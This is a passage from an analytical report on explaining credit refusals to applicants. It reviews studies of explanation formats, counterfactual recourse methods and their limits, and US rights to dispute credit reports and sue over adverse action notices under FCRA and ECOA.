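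In a preliminary study, the researchers asked 58 people what they would want to contest. Nearly half named the factors or the weight the lender gave them, and ten named the use of AI. Ruth's right to dispute errors in her credit report covers neither complaint. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects’ Needs for Meaningful Contestability* that people also want help understanding and contesting a decision, and want the right people to take responsibility. That study was about AI in public services, where people may expect more help than from a bank.

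### Reasons outside the applicant's control

Binns and colleagues also interviewed 19 people as they worked through imaginary cases. One approved of a refusal because the lender had told the applicant what income or loan size would have led to approval. Another thought a woman did not deserve her result because "she didn't make any poor decisions that led to this". A third pointed out that people don't choose their gender or where they are born.

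So people may well think a refusal is less deserved when it rests on something the applicant couldn't control. But these participants were objecting to the lender's use of the factor. A lender that kept using the factor but stopped mentioning it might get better ratings for the same decision.

*Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021) reports a June 2020 experiment in which 800 people from a consumer panel imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. In half of the scenarios, the applicant was a woman whom the algorithm would have accepted if she had been a man. In the other half, the algorithm did not use sex. Within each half, groups of 100 received no explanation, a full points table, a bar chart of each factor's influence, or two changes that would have led to approval. The changes involved only the size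 and length of the loan, which the applicant could alter.

The table gives the share of participants who criticised the decision when invited to comment.

| Explanation | Algorithm did not use sex | Sexist refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Points table | 35% | 51% |
| Bar chart | 44% | 55% |
| Two possible changes | 39% | 38% |

Participants who learned only what they could change were no more critical of the sexist refusal than of the other one, and less critical of it than people who received no explanation, 55% of whom complained. With the points table, the sexist refusal drew significantly more criticism. With the bar chart, the increase in criticism could have been due to chance, but ratings of fairness and trust fell. John-Mathews also asked whether participants wanted to contest the decision, but the differences between sexist and other refusals were too uncertain to support a conclusion for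 any explanation.

The advice was accurate, but one piece was odd. People learned that the algorithm would have approved them if they had asked for between €3,000 and €4,000, at least twice what they wanted.

The explanations in the experiment differed in format as well as in the factors they mentioned, so the format may explain part of the result. The points table for the sexist refusal also contains a mistake, at least as printed in the paper's appendix. The woman's points add up to 243, not the stated 201, which puts her above the pass mark of 210. A participant who checked the sum could have thought the refusal unfair for a reason unrelated to sex.

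None of these experiments compared two otherwise identical letters, one citing something the applicant could change and the other something she couldn't. Such a comparison would be easy to run and would be more relevant to Ruth's case.

### High ratings for wrong decisions

In the sexist scenario, a lender that tested several explanations on its customers and kept the one that drew the fewest complaints would have chosen the one that left out sex. John-Mathews stresses that nobody at the company needs to intend this, because choosing explanations by customers' reactions is enough to cause it.

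The main difficulty in interpreting all the fairness ratings is that a good explanation of a sound decision should raise them, but so might a soothing explanation of a wrong one. The explanations that Binns and colleagues used did not come from real models, so the ratings could not depend on whether an explanation was faithful. Schoeffer and colleagues did use a real model, but they acknowledge never comparing a trustworthy system with an untrustworthy one. They write that more explanation of an untrustworthy system would ideally make people feel better informed and trust it less.

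A later experiment gives some reason to doubt that this happens. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl studied people who made decisions with the help of AI recommendations. Explanations changed how fair the participants thought the system was, and those views were related to how readily they followed its recommendations. But the explanations did not help them tell which recommendations were correct. Applicants differ from these decision-makers because they can at least recognise a false statement about themselves.

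The ability to spot a bad decision may also depend on education. Among participants who saw the points table or the bar chart, John-Mathews found that 46% of those with higher education criticised the ordinary refusal and 62% criticised the sexist one. For those without higher education, the figures were 31% and 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If lenders' mistakes come to light only when applicants complain, applicants with less education may get less protection.

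Researchers could run a better experiment by giving some participants a letter with the true reason for their rejection and others a letter with a false one, then counting how many noticed the false reason. If a type of notice led people to trust the true letter and doubt the false one, that would be evidence in its favour.

### Real refusals and real notices

The refusals in the four largest of these experiments were imaginary. Only a quarter of the 325 people in the larger online study by Binns and colleagues had ever applied for a loan. Yurrita and colleagues told Kim's story in the third person because people tend to judge a decision as less fair when it goes against them. That helps isolate the effect of an explanation, but Ruth really was refused. She might be angrier than the people who read about Kim and give the same letter a lower rating. She might also read it more carefully, since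 she still needs $6,000.

A person who has actually been refused credit can also act on the letter by checking her credit report, disputing an entry or applying elsewhere. The four experiments measured none of these actions. At most, participants reported whether they would like to contest the decision. A field experiment could randomly vary the wording of real notices and track what recipients did next, but it would need a lender's cooperation.

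*Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) reports that some analysts consider adverse action notices rarely actionable or consumer-friendly, and so of limited practical value. These analysts are judging the letters, not counting how many people read or use them. "Rarely actionable" is too harsh if it refers only to raising a score, since reasons have other uses, but the complaint about unfriendly wording is harder to answer.

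VantageScore, a company that produces credit scores, acknowledged in about 2017 that the standard phrases for the key factors behind a score had not been very consumer-friendly. It said that its own newer phrases were clearer, but it had a commercial interest in saying so. Clearer phrases for those factors would still leave the lender's own principal reasons as vague as before.

The Federal Reserve reported in 2011 that, in consumer tests of financial disclosures, small changes in wording could significantly improve understanding. Well-designed headings and tables made people more willing to read a document, and some context helped them understand it. The findings concern financial disclosures in general, so they may not apply fully to a letter that brings bad news. Still, the two phrases in Ruth's letter lack context.

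A notice might also do some good even if nobody reads it. O'Shaughnessy cites an officer at one lender who said that the duty to give reasons makes developers consider, when choosing a model's variables, whether they would be comfortable making them public. The Senate committee hoped for this effect in 1976, but one officer's remark is weak evidence that it is widespread.

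## Advice on what to change compared with grounds for a challenge

A rejected applicant may want to know how to get approved next time, or whether the lender was wrong to refuse her. Advice about things she can change helps with the next application, but to challenge the refusal she needs to know what decided it, including anything she cannot change. A notice has room for about four reasons, so a lender that fills it with advice may leave out the grounds for a challenge.

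Most research on explaining refusals to applicants has focused on advice aimed at recourse, the ability to get a different decision by changing one's own circumstances.

### The smallest change that leads to approval

Advice on what to change is usually a counterfactual explanation, such as "Had your income been $5,000 higher, you would have got the loan." *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed giving people statements like this without explaining how the model works inside. To produce one, the lender only has to feed altered applications into the model and see which ones it approves.

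Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, set out the search as a minimisation problem:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = approval and x′ ∈ A

Here x is the applicant's data, x′ is an altered version, f is the model's decision, and d measures how far apart the two versions are. A is the set of versions the applicant could bring about. The computer searches for the smallest allowed change that would turn a refusal into an approval. Designers can add penalties for changing many factors at once or for producing a combination that no real applicant has.

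The designer marks a factor as fixed by requiring it to have the same value in the counterfactual x′ as in the applicant's data x. The search then never suggests changing that factor, however much it hurt the applicant. Verma and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose bank refuses her a mortgage. She cannot become ten years younger, so the search should leave her age alone and suggest, say, earning $10,000 more. But if her age was the main reason for the refusal, she will not learn that from the suggestion. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual explanations do not explicitly answer the question of why a decision was made.

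### Owen's 45 points

Owen's scorecard total was 175, which is 45 points below the pass mark. He can act on two items within a few weeks. He already has full marks for income against debts.

| Change | Points gained | New total (220 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay off his cards | 25 | 200 |
| Buy a newer car | 15 | 190 |
| Do both | 40 | 215 |
| Remove a late payment recorded by mistake | 45 | 220 |

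Owen can't change his own circumstances in a way that would get him approved, except by waiting for years. But suppose he made the late payment on his credit report on time, and the card company reported it wrongly. Removing the error would raise his payment history from 55 points to 100 and bring his total exactly to the pass mark.

A search that could vary every factor might well find the one past-payment entry that Owen should dispute, since changing one factor is enough to change the decision. But anyone designing an advice tool would mark past payments as fixed to keep the advice realistic. The search would then find no answer at all, and the tool would not show Owen the entry.

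His lender could lawfully send either of two notices, but only the one that compares him with all applicants mentions payment history. Even this more useful notice would not state that correcting this one entry would be enough.

A lender trying to help might list only "card utilisation" and "age of automobile", the two reasons Owen can act on. He might use his savings to pay down his cards, borrow elsewhere to buy a car, reapply, and be rejected again with 215 points. That notice would also break Regulation B, because it leaves out the length of his credit history, which is his largest shortfall in both comparisons.

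### What the advice takes for granted

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) connect the principal reasons on American notices with procedural justice, since an applicant deserves to know which factors dominated the decision. They see counterfactual explanations as being for planning. They warn that an explanation designed around what is easiest to change might conceal that a decision depended largely on something like race, and might even persuade the applicant that the result had been under her control.

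They also doubt that the advice works as well as it appears to, partly because one action can affect several factors at once. A man who reads that he needs a higher income might move to a better-paid job. This resets his length of employment, which the model may also count, so he could still fall short. If he waits for a raise instead, both factors improve, and a smaller increase in pay would be enough.

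Another difficulty is deciding which change is smallest. Income comes in dollars and employment in years, so the computer needs a common scale. A usual choice is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| / mⱼ

where mⱼ measures how widely people in the lender's data typically differ on factor j. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in a job, and another whose data make it $10,000. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either lender by earning $8,000 more or by staying in her job another year. For the lender with the $5,000 scale, the year is the smaller change, so it advises her to stay. The other lender tells her to earn more. Neither scale reflects how hard the changes would be for her.

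Lenders also don't know what else is going on in an applicant's life. Someone about to take a job with better health insurance should probably not stay in her current job to build a longer employment record. A lender could give better advice if it knew about her health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her life to respect her choices.

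The advice may also go out of date, because lenders routinely retrain their models. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could agree by contract to approve anyone who makes the stated change within a set period. Such a commitment would be far more useful to an applicant than a prediction, although lenders would presumably be cautious about offering it.

Finally, a lender decides the interest rate as well as whether to lend. An applicant might learn that a higher income would get her a loan, but not that the loan would be expensive or that paying down debt would get her a cheaper one. The lender chooses which change to mention and could choose the one that earns it more. Barocas and colleagues want the law to make lenders disclose at least the method behind their explanations. Owen would then also have learned that his notice depended on a choice of comparison group.

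### Applicants with no route to approval

Owen's scorecard is invented, but real ones can leave applicants in the same position. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) studies linear models, which add up weighted factors as a scorecard adds points. It proves that everyone has a route to approval if people can raise or lower at least one factor without limit, because a large enough change makes up for any shortfall elsewhere. That guarantee doesn't extend to scorecards, because they cap the points for each item. Owen, for example, can earn at most 55 for card utilisation.

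They also showed that a single factor an applicant can't change can make approval impossible. Suppose an applicant can earn one point on each of d yes-or-no items, all of which she can change, and needs d points to pass. If a past bankruptcy subtracts more than one point, Denise, the baker who went bankrupt after an illness, will score below d − 1 even if she earns the point on every item.

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, developed a way to find such people. For each refused applicant, a computer lists the reachable set, which contains every profile the applicant could get to by allowed actions:

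R(x) = {x + a : a ∈ A(x)}

Each action a is a list of changes to the factors, with aⱼ = 0 for any fixed factor j. A(x) is now the set of actions open to that applicant. The computer runs the model on every profile these actions can produce. If none of them passes, no available action can get the applicant approved. Suppose Owen's scorecard has four bands for card utilisation and three for age of automobile, and he is in the lowest band for both. He can reach twelve profiles, including his current one, and the best scores 215.

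The researchers applied this to three public lending datasets and three types of model. They used only constraints that nobody could dispute, such as that a person whose account history lengthens by two years also gets two years older. The share of refused applicants with no route to approval ranged from 0.2% to 31.3%. The highest share came from a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) on home-equity loan data from the scoring company FICO. On the same data, the share was 22.3% for XGBoost, another tree model that was about equally accurate. By choosing XGBoost, a lender could therefore leave more people a route to approval with almost no loss of accuracy.

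These percentages may understate the problem, because real applicants face constraints that the researchers left out, such as a lack of savings. But someone like Owen could count as having no route even though he could win a dispute, because correcting the record doesn't change his circumstances.

Common advice tools often miss these cases. DiCE, for example, gave impossible advice to 42.1% of the applicants whom XGBoost refused on the FICO data, and found no route to approval for another 21.1% who had one. The errors came largely from constraints that link several factors. When the researchers enforced only simple rules about single factors, such as not letting a value decrease, about 99% of applicants refused by a linear model appeared to have a route. With all the constraints enforced, 22.2% had none.

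A lender may also find it hard to recognise a refusal as a mistake when the applicant can do nothing to change it. Lenders see repayment only from people they approve, so this applicant never gets to show that she would have repaid. Kothari and colleagues connect this problem with the 26 million Americans who have no credit record with the bureaus. They recommend testing a model for refusals that applicants cannot change before a lender starts using it.

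### Changeable reasons that would not help

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, asked how often the reasons on a notice would lead to approval if the applicant acted on them. They define the responsiveness score of factor j as the share of allowed changes to that factor, made alone, that lead to approval:

μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

In their example, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works, so it scores 1. Age scores 0 because she can't change it, and all of Owen's factors would also score 0.

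Cheon and colleagues used the same three datasets as Kothari and colleagues. For each refused applicant, they took the four most important factors according to SHAP, the Shapley-based tool that many lenders use, and checked whether changing any one of them would be enough. They then repeated the test after removing factors that nobody can change. These are the results for a logistic regression:

| Share of refused applicants | FICO home-equity data (5,842 people) | German credit data (1,000) | Give Me Some Credit (120,268) |
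|---|---|---|---|
| No route to approval | 22.2% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| Need to change two or more factors together | 36.8% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Could qualify by changing one factor | 41.0% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| No SHAP reason would be enough alone | 77.3% | 100% | 46.8% |
| The same, after removing fixed factors | 70.3% | 65.1% | 33.1% |

On the FICO data, 41% of applicants had a reason that was sufficient by itself. The other 59% had no such reason for any method to find. SHAP found one for 22.7% of applicants, a little over half of those who had one. The reasons given to the remaining 77.3% were not all useless, since some of these applicants could have qualified by changing two of the listed factors together. The German result is harder to excuse, because almost three-quarters of applicants had a sufficient reason and SHAP named it for none of them.

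Removing the fixed factors helped less than one might expect on the FICO data. Many of the factors that took their place were ones applicants could change and still not get the loan, like Owen's car. The results also depend heavily on the model. Using XGBoost on the FICO data, Cheon and colleagues found that 53.1% of refused applicants had no route to approval, while Kothari and colleagues had reported 22.3%, presumably because the two teams trained the model differently.

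Even a responsive factor can mislead if the notice doesn't give the direction and size of the change needed. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with exact values, one applicant was using 99% of his available credit. The model would have approved him at 66% or at 50%, but not at 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could qualify only by earning at least $581 less.

Cheon and colleagues propose listing only responsive factors. If no action can change the decision, they would withhold the explanation and alert the model's developers or regulators. That makes sense for advice, because a list of reasons might lead such an applicant to make changes that won't help. But ECOA has no exception for applicants who can't change the decision, and a lender that followed the proposal would give Owen no reasons. Cheon and colleagues recognise that notices are also meant to help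 people correct errors and detect discrimination, but reply that many of these aims can be met by other means, such as audits. An audit might well uncover discrimination, but it would be very unlikely to catch one card company's mistake about Owen.

### What a challenge needs

Wachter and colleagues thought that counterfactual explanations would help people contest decisions too. A woman who learns that she was refused a loan because of her low income can check whether the lender had the right figure. They write that knowing why the model counts income may be desirable but is "not absolutely necessary" for such a challenge. They concede that counterfactuals may be insufficient where it is important to understand how the system works or why it made a decision, and that they provide no statistical evidence of bias. So an applicant can dispute the facts without knowing the model's logic, but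 probably needs to know it to dispute the rule. Ruth could dispute only the rule, because her facts are all correct.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are more pessimistic. They argue that advice assumes the lender and the applicant are cooperating, but a challenge is adversarial, and a lender may prefer explanations that hide its mistakes. They also argue that the factors useful for advice and for a challenge tend not to overlap, because applicants can act only on what they can change, and the factors a lender should not have used, such as race, are mostly things they can't. The second argument is persuasive for discrimination but less so for errors. Owen could challenge his card utilisation figure if it is wrong, and he could also lower his utilisation by paying down his cards.

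Huang and Grote's example of an error is Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the mistake only if it mentioned that ratio and gave a threshold she already met. It would be simpler for the bank to show Aisha the figures it holds and ask whether they are right. They would also let people put a limited number of "what if" questions to the model, with a case worker to help choose them. Owen could ask what his score would be without the late payment. The limit is necessary because unlimited questions could let someone reconstruct the model or work out other people's private information. Case workers would be expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much expense is reasonable.

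An applicant who finds something odd in an explanation still has to show that it bears on her own case. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, consider a lender that approves anyone whose estimated probability of repayment is above a threshold τ. They call a decision contestable if the model's estimate from the data on file and the true probability for people with the applicant's correct data fall on opposite sides of τ. They prove that a conflict between common sense and a typical explanation shows at most that the model is wrong about somebody similar. For example, an applicant who could qualify only by earning less has found a fault in the model, but its decision about her may still be correct.

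Freiesleben and colleagues look for stronger evidence. For them, wrong data are enough to support a challenge if the correct data would reverse the decision and the lender stands by its model. Owen's 220 points meet this condition, though he would need to see the calculation to prove it.

Disagreement between equally good models also gives an applicant grounds for a challenge, even if her file contains no errors. Suppose a lender could have built a hundred models from the same data by equally defensible methods, and 60 would refuse Ruth while 40 would approve her. Whichever answer her data justify, a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of getting it wrong. In general, the chance is at least the smaller of the two shares. This doesn't prove that Ruth's refusal was a mistake, but it shows that the refusal depended partly on an arbitrary choice. The lender would have to train the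 extra models to find out whether they disagree.

An applicant can also offer evidence that the model did not use, as Ruth could with her steady job. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, provided the lender makes the best possible use of it. Real lenders have no formula for how much a letter from an employer should count, so somebody would have to read it and make a judgement.

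### Three ways to lay out a notice

A lender that wanted to support both recourse and challenges could mix reasons and advice in a single list. The letter would stay short, but an applicant could not tell whether an item was listed because it mattered to the decision or because it was easy to change. The list would also have little room for advice, since Owen's four principal reasons already fill it and dropping one would make the notice unlawful.

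The notice could instead keep the list of principal reasons and mark each one as changeable or not. The labels would cost the lender almost nothing, and Ruth would see at once that she could change neither of her reasons. But the lender would have to decide whether Owen's car counts as changeable when he can't get a loan to buy a newer one. The labels could also mislead Owen. "Changeable" beside his cards and his car might lead him to think that dealing with them would get him approved, and "not changeable" beside his payment history might put him off checking the entry that is wrong.

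Separating the reasons from the advice would avoid most of this. The lender would choose the principal reasons by how much each contributed to the refusal and print what it had on record beside each one, for example "Payment history: one payment 30 days late, November 2024". Owen would probably spot the mistake immediately. The advice would go in its own paragraph and include only changes that the lender had tested on its model and that the applicant could realistically make. Owen would learn that no change he could make within six months would have led to approval, which is unwelcome but might stop him from buying a car.

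The letter would be longer, and because it often has to include the key factors behind a credit score too, some readers would confuse the lists. The advice might also stop being true when the lender retrained its model, unless the lender promised to honour it. None of these researchers tested the three layouts on applicants, so the case for separate lists is based on reasoning alone. If a lender can make only one improvement, it should print the recorded facts and leave out the advice, because Owen can learn from many sources that he should pay down his cards, but only the lender can tell him which late payment it counted.

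## What a rejected applicant in the United States can contest

Suppose Owen learns that his lender counted a payment as late when he had made it on time. Federal law gives him a detailed procedure for correcting his credit report, but the lender does not have to reconsider his application once the report is corrected. Ruth has less recourse, because every fact in her letter is correct and the procedure covers only factual errors.

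A rejected applicant may object that the lender used wrong data or misapplied its own rule, say by adding up the points incorrectly. She may also object that the rule is unjustified or illegal, or that the lender's stated reasons are vague or untrue. Federal law treats these objections very differently.

| Objection | Who has to hear it | What the applicant must show | What she can win |
|---|---|---|---|
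| Wrong data in a credit report | The bureau, and then a court | Enough detail for the bureau to investigate | A correction, and damages if the investigation was poor |
| Wrong data from elsewhere | Usually nobody | Whatever persuades the lender | Whatever the lender offers |
| Rule misapplied to her case | Usually nobody | Whatever persuades the lender | Whatever the lender offers |
| Bad rule | A court, if the rule is illegal | Usually unlawful discrimination | Damages, or an order to stop using the rule |
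| Missing, vague or false reasons | A court | A breach of the notice rules | Damages, legal fees and perhaps a proper notice |

### Disputing an entry in a credit report

Owen's notice names the bureau that supplied his credit report, and he has 60 days to ask for a free copy. The report shows a card payment 30 days late in November 2024. He writes to the bureau to dispute the entry, at no charge, and encloses a bank statement showing when he paid.

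Under the FCRA, the bureau has five business days to pass the dispute to the card company, with all the relevant information Owen sent. It must finish its reinvestigation within 30 days of receiving the dispute, or 45 if he sends more evidence during those 30 days. The bureau may drop a dispute it reasonably considers frivolous, for example because he gave too little information to investigate, but it must tell him why.

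If the bureau finds the entry inaccurate or incomplete, or cannot verify it, the bureau must correct or delete the entry. It then has five business days to send Owen the result. If he loses, he can add a short statement of his side to the file, but the statement will not affect a score calculated only from the coded entries.

If Owen wins, he can have the bureau send the correction to any lender that obtained his report in the past six months. That includes the lender that refused him, but the lender has no duty to act on it. Owen would now reach the pass mark, so he could apply again or ask the lender to reopen his application, though the lender might have raised its pass mark by then.

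A full right to contest requires that someone able to change the decision consider the challenge. An FCRA dispute does not guarantee this, because the bureau must consider Owen's challenge but only the lender can approve his loan, and the lender does not have to consider the challenge.

Owen can sue the bureau if it wrongly confirms the entry, but he must show that it failed to investigate reasonably. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a bureau may have to do more than ask the original creditor and repeat the answer. Owen can also sue the card company under FCRA for a poor investigation, but only if the dispute reached it through the bureau. The company must also investigate disputes he sends it directly, but he can't sue it under FCRA for handling those badly.

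Owen can recover his actual losses if the violation was negligent. If it was wilful, he can instead claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a loss, and the court may add punitive damages. He must sue within two years of discovering the violation and within five years of when it happened.

### Complaints and error rates

An applicant who cannot resolve a problem with a credit bureau or lender can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company for a response. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024 (Berry, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, 2026). The CFPB blamed the increase on abuse by credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge entries in their reports, and by social media influencers. It announced several changes to its complaint process on 24 June (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After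 Credit Reporting Surge*, 2026).

Errors in credit reports surely did not double in a year, so the Bureau is probably right that something else drove much of the increase in complaints, but that doesn't show that most of them were baseless. A credit repair firm may send the same letter for a client with a real error and for one who wants an accurately reported late payment removed. The Bureau has to filter out the second client's complaint without also discarding the first client's.

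In August the Bureau went further and said it would stop publishing consumers' accounts of their complaints. For more than a decade, consumers could choose to publish these accounts in a public database. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers*, quotes the Bureau's explanation that the accounts were a "less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences". Consumer advocates objected that the change would make patterns of alleged misconduct harder for the public to see, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*.

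The Bureau's description of the accounts is fair, but it is a better reason not to treat them as a survey than to hide them. A refused applicant sees only her own letter, so if a lender sent the same implausible reason to hundreds of people, the database was one of the few places where a journalist or lawyer might have noticed. People can still complain, and Jacobs writes that the system helps them get responses and sometimes fixes.

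In 2024 the magazine publisher Consumer Reports and the advocacy group WorkMoney asked more than 4,000 volunteers to check their credit reports. About 44% found at least one mistake, and 27% found one that could affect their finances. People who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer, so both shares are probably higher than in the general population.

The best evidence comes from a 2012 report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for enforcing FCRA. Researchers helped 1,001 people, chosen to resemble the population with credit reports, go through their reports from all three national bureaus.

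| Outcome in the FTC study | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Disputed at least one potentially important error | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 21% |
| Had a credit score change as a result | 13% |
| Moved to a better credit risk category on at least one report | 5% |

About four in five people who filed disputes got at least some change to their credit reports. Most of the changes would have made little difference to a lender, but if one in twenty of the country's roughly 200 million credit users has an error that would matter, that is about 10 million people.

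Complaints to the CFPB succeeded much less often. In January 2022, the CFPB reported on complaints from people who appeared to have already disputed an entry with the credit bureau, so these were presumably harder cases than those in the FTC study. The three national credit bureaus said they had given relief in less than 2% of these complaints in 2021, down from nearly 25% in 2019. The fall is more troubling than the low rate itself, since it seems unlikely that consumers' cases became so much weaker in two years.

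### When the record came from somewhere else

Owen can use the dispute procedure because the late payment appeared in a credit report. If his lender had learned of it elsewhere, he might have had no formal way to correct it.

This distinction matters more as lenders use new kinds of records. In a speech on 16 November 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said, "we need to reduce the risk that AI reinforces biases in consumer lending". He also said that developers struggle to make their models explainable and legally precise, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). Two days later, PYMNTS reported that the Federal Reserve had warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies. PYMNTS also noted that a borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the record.

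Suppose Ruth's former landlord confuses her with another tenant and reports that she paid her rent late. The same mistake could reach a lender in several ways.

| How the lender learned about her rent | What Ruth can find out under FCRA | Can she require a reinvestigation under FCRA? |
|---|---|---|
| A tenant-screening company's report | The company's name and the contents of its file | Yes |
| A telephone call to the landlord | The nature of the information, if she asks in writing within 60 days | No |
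| Bank statements that Ruth supplied | Nothing further | No |

The landlord falls outside the dispute procedure because the FCRA does not treat a person's account of his own dealings with someone as a consumer report. This makes some sense, since a landlord who answers one telephone call is not in the business of keeping files on people. But the mistake harms Ruth just as much, and it may be harder for her to discover because the lender doesn't have to tell her who supplied the information.

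ECOA requires the lender to tell Ruth if late rent was a principal reason for the refusal, regardless of where it got the information. She could then send the lender her receipts, but the lender, unlike a bureau, would not have to investigate them.

None of these routes helps her if the record is accurate but acts as a proxy. If she disputes such a record, the bureau will confirm that she paid late and close the dispute. The warning in Governor Barr's speech may influence bank examiners, but it gives applicants no new rights.

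### The lender's decision and the rule behind it

No federal law gives people a general right to have a refusal of credit reconsidered, and neither FCRA nor ECOA requires a lender to hear an appeal. Many credit card companies will reconsider an application if the applicant calls, but they do this voluntarily and set their own terms.

Some borrowers have a narrower right to appeal. Parents who are refused a federal PLUS loan for a child's education because of their credit history can appeal to the Department of Education, but they have to document extenuating circumstances. An illness like Denise's might qualify, but her bakery could not have applied for such a loan. The CFPB's 2013 rules for companies that manage mortgages also gave many homeowners an appeal if the company refused to modify their loan, and required it to assign the appeal to staff who had not made the first decision. These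 examples show that credit decisions can be made open to appeal, but Congress and the regulators have not made this the general rule.

Without an appeal, an applicant has little chance of proving that the lender misapplied its own rule. Suppose Ruth's lender accidentally used a scorecard meant for car loans. Her letter might still list two true facts about her, and she would need to see the scorecard to detect the mistake. If she did, she would be relying on the lender's self-interest to get it fixed, though the lender would probably want to fix it, since it presumably chose its rule for good commercial reasons.

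Regulation B gives applicants slightly more than that. It requires lenders to consider evidence like the medical records and payslips Denise offered, so she could sue a lender that refused to look at them. She would have no case if the lender looked at them and still rejected her.

The rule itself is even harder to challenge. Ruth might argue, perhaps correctly, that length of residence predicts repayment poorly, but ECOA does not forbid lenders to use weak predictors. Age is a partial exception, because a lender may score it directly only in a statistically sound system. For other factors, she would generally need to show that the rule discriminates on a protected characteristic, which requires evidence about other applicants.

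The CFPB's 2026 amendments to Regulation B narrowed the grounds for such a claim, but National Mortgage Professional's *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* notes that courts still ultimately decide what ECOA permits. The amendments did not change the Fair Housing Act, which could help a mortgage applicant but not Ruth, who wants an ordinary personal loan.

### Suing over the reasons

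An applicant can sue a lender under ECOA for failing to give proper reasons, and she does not have to prove discrimination. She has five years from the violation to sue. This is probably the strongest right a rejected applicant has against the lender itself, although it covers only the lender's notice, not the decision to refuse her credit.

One of the leading cases is *Fischl*, a 1983 appeals court decision. General Motors' finance company had refused Fischl a car loan and told him that his credit references were insufficient. The phrase came from the official sample form, but the court held that the company had relied on the form too mechanically and had not told him what was wrong with his references.

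A federal trial court in Missouri was more lenient in *Higgins v. J.C. Penney* (1986). It accepted "type of bank accounts" and "type of credit references" as specific reasons, though neither phrase told the applicant which type would have been better. The official comments on Regulation B support that result, since they let lenders name a factor without explaining how it counted. So Ruth would probably lose a suit claiming that "Length of residence" was too vague.

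According to the American Bar Association's *Adverse action notice compliance considerations for creditors that use AI*, courts require reasons detailed enough to be informative. In comments to House Democrats, NCLC (2026) cites a 2006 trial court decision, *Aikens v. Northwestern Dodge*, for the point that lenders need not use the exact wording of the sample forms. A lender should therefore find it harder to excuse an inaccurate reason by saying that no reason on the sample checklist fitted.

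Other cases concern companies that sent no notice because they did not think they had refused anyone. In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004), a car dealer checked a customer's credit report and decided not to send her application to any lender. An appeals court held that the dealer had itself taken adverse action and owed her a notice. In *Schlegel v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2013), the bank agreed to change the terms of a couple's mortgage and then treated them as in default under the old terms. The court let the couple sue, reasoning that going back on the agreement amounted to revoking credit, so the bank should have given its reasons.

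An applicant who wins in court can recover her actual losses and her legal fees. The court may add punitive damages of up to $10,000 if the lender behaved badly enough, for example by recklessly disregarding the law. It can also order the lender to comply with the law, for example by sending a proper notice. It would not normally order the lender to make the loan, because the refusal may have been justified even if the lender explained it badly.

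An applicant's actual losses may be small or hard to prove. Suppose Owen's lender had sent no reasons, and he discovered the false late payment six months later. He could claim that the delay made him pay more for credit elsewhere, but Ruth could hardly show that a fuller explanation of her short residence would have saved her any money.

Congress also capped punitive damages in class actions at $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. If a large bank sent vague letters to 100,000 people, the cap would come to at most $5 each. The case might still be worth bringing for the legal fees and the court order, but the damages alone would not deter the bank.

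The Supreme Court made such suits harder in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about misleading credit files. It held that anyone seeking damages in federal court must have suffered a concrete harm, even if Congress has given them a right to sue. A missing notice may not count as a concrete harm by itself. Owen could point to the error he would have corrected, but an applicant whose letter omitted an accurate reason they could not change might struggle to show that the omission affected them. This requirement fits poorly with the view that lenders owe people reasons as a matter of fair treatment, because applicants would have to show what difference the reasons would have made.

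Lenders have a defence for inadvertent errors in notices, such as clerical or electronic mistakes, if they had reasonable procedures for avoiding them and correct the errors once they discover them. A lender that never tested its explanation tool would struggle to claim that its procedures were reasonable. But an applicant has to suspect that the stated reasons are wrong before contesting them.

Some writers would weaken the duty to give reasons when lenders use AI. Eric Knight (2020), in *AI and Machine Learning-Based Credit Underwriting and Adverse Action Under the ECOA*, argues that the average consumer would not understand the reasons behind such decisions, and that strict notice rules could lead lenders to abandon models that help people with little credit history. He cites a CFPB estimate that 26 million adults had no credit record and another 19 million had records too thin or too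 old to score.

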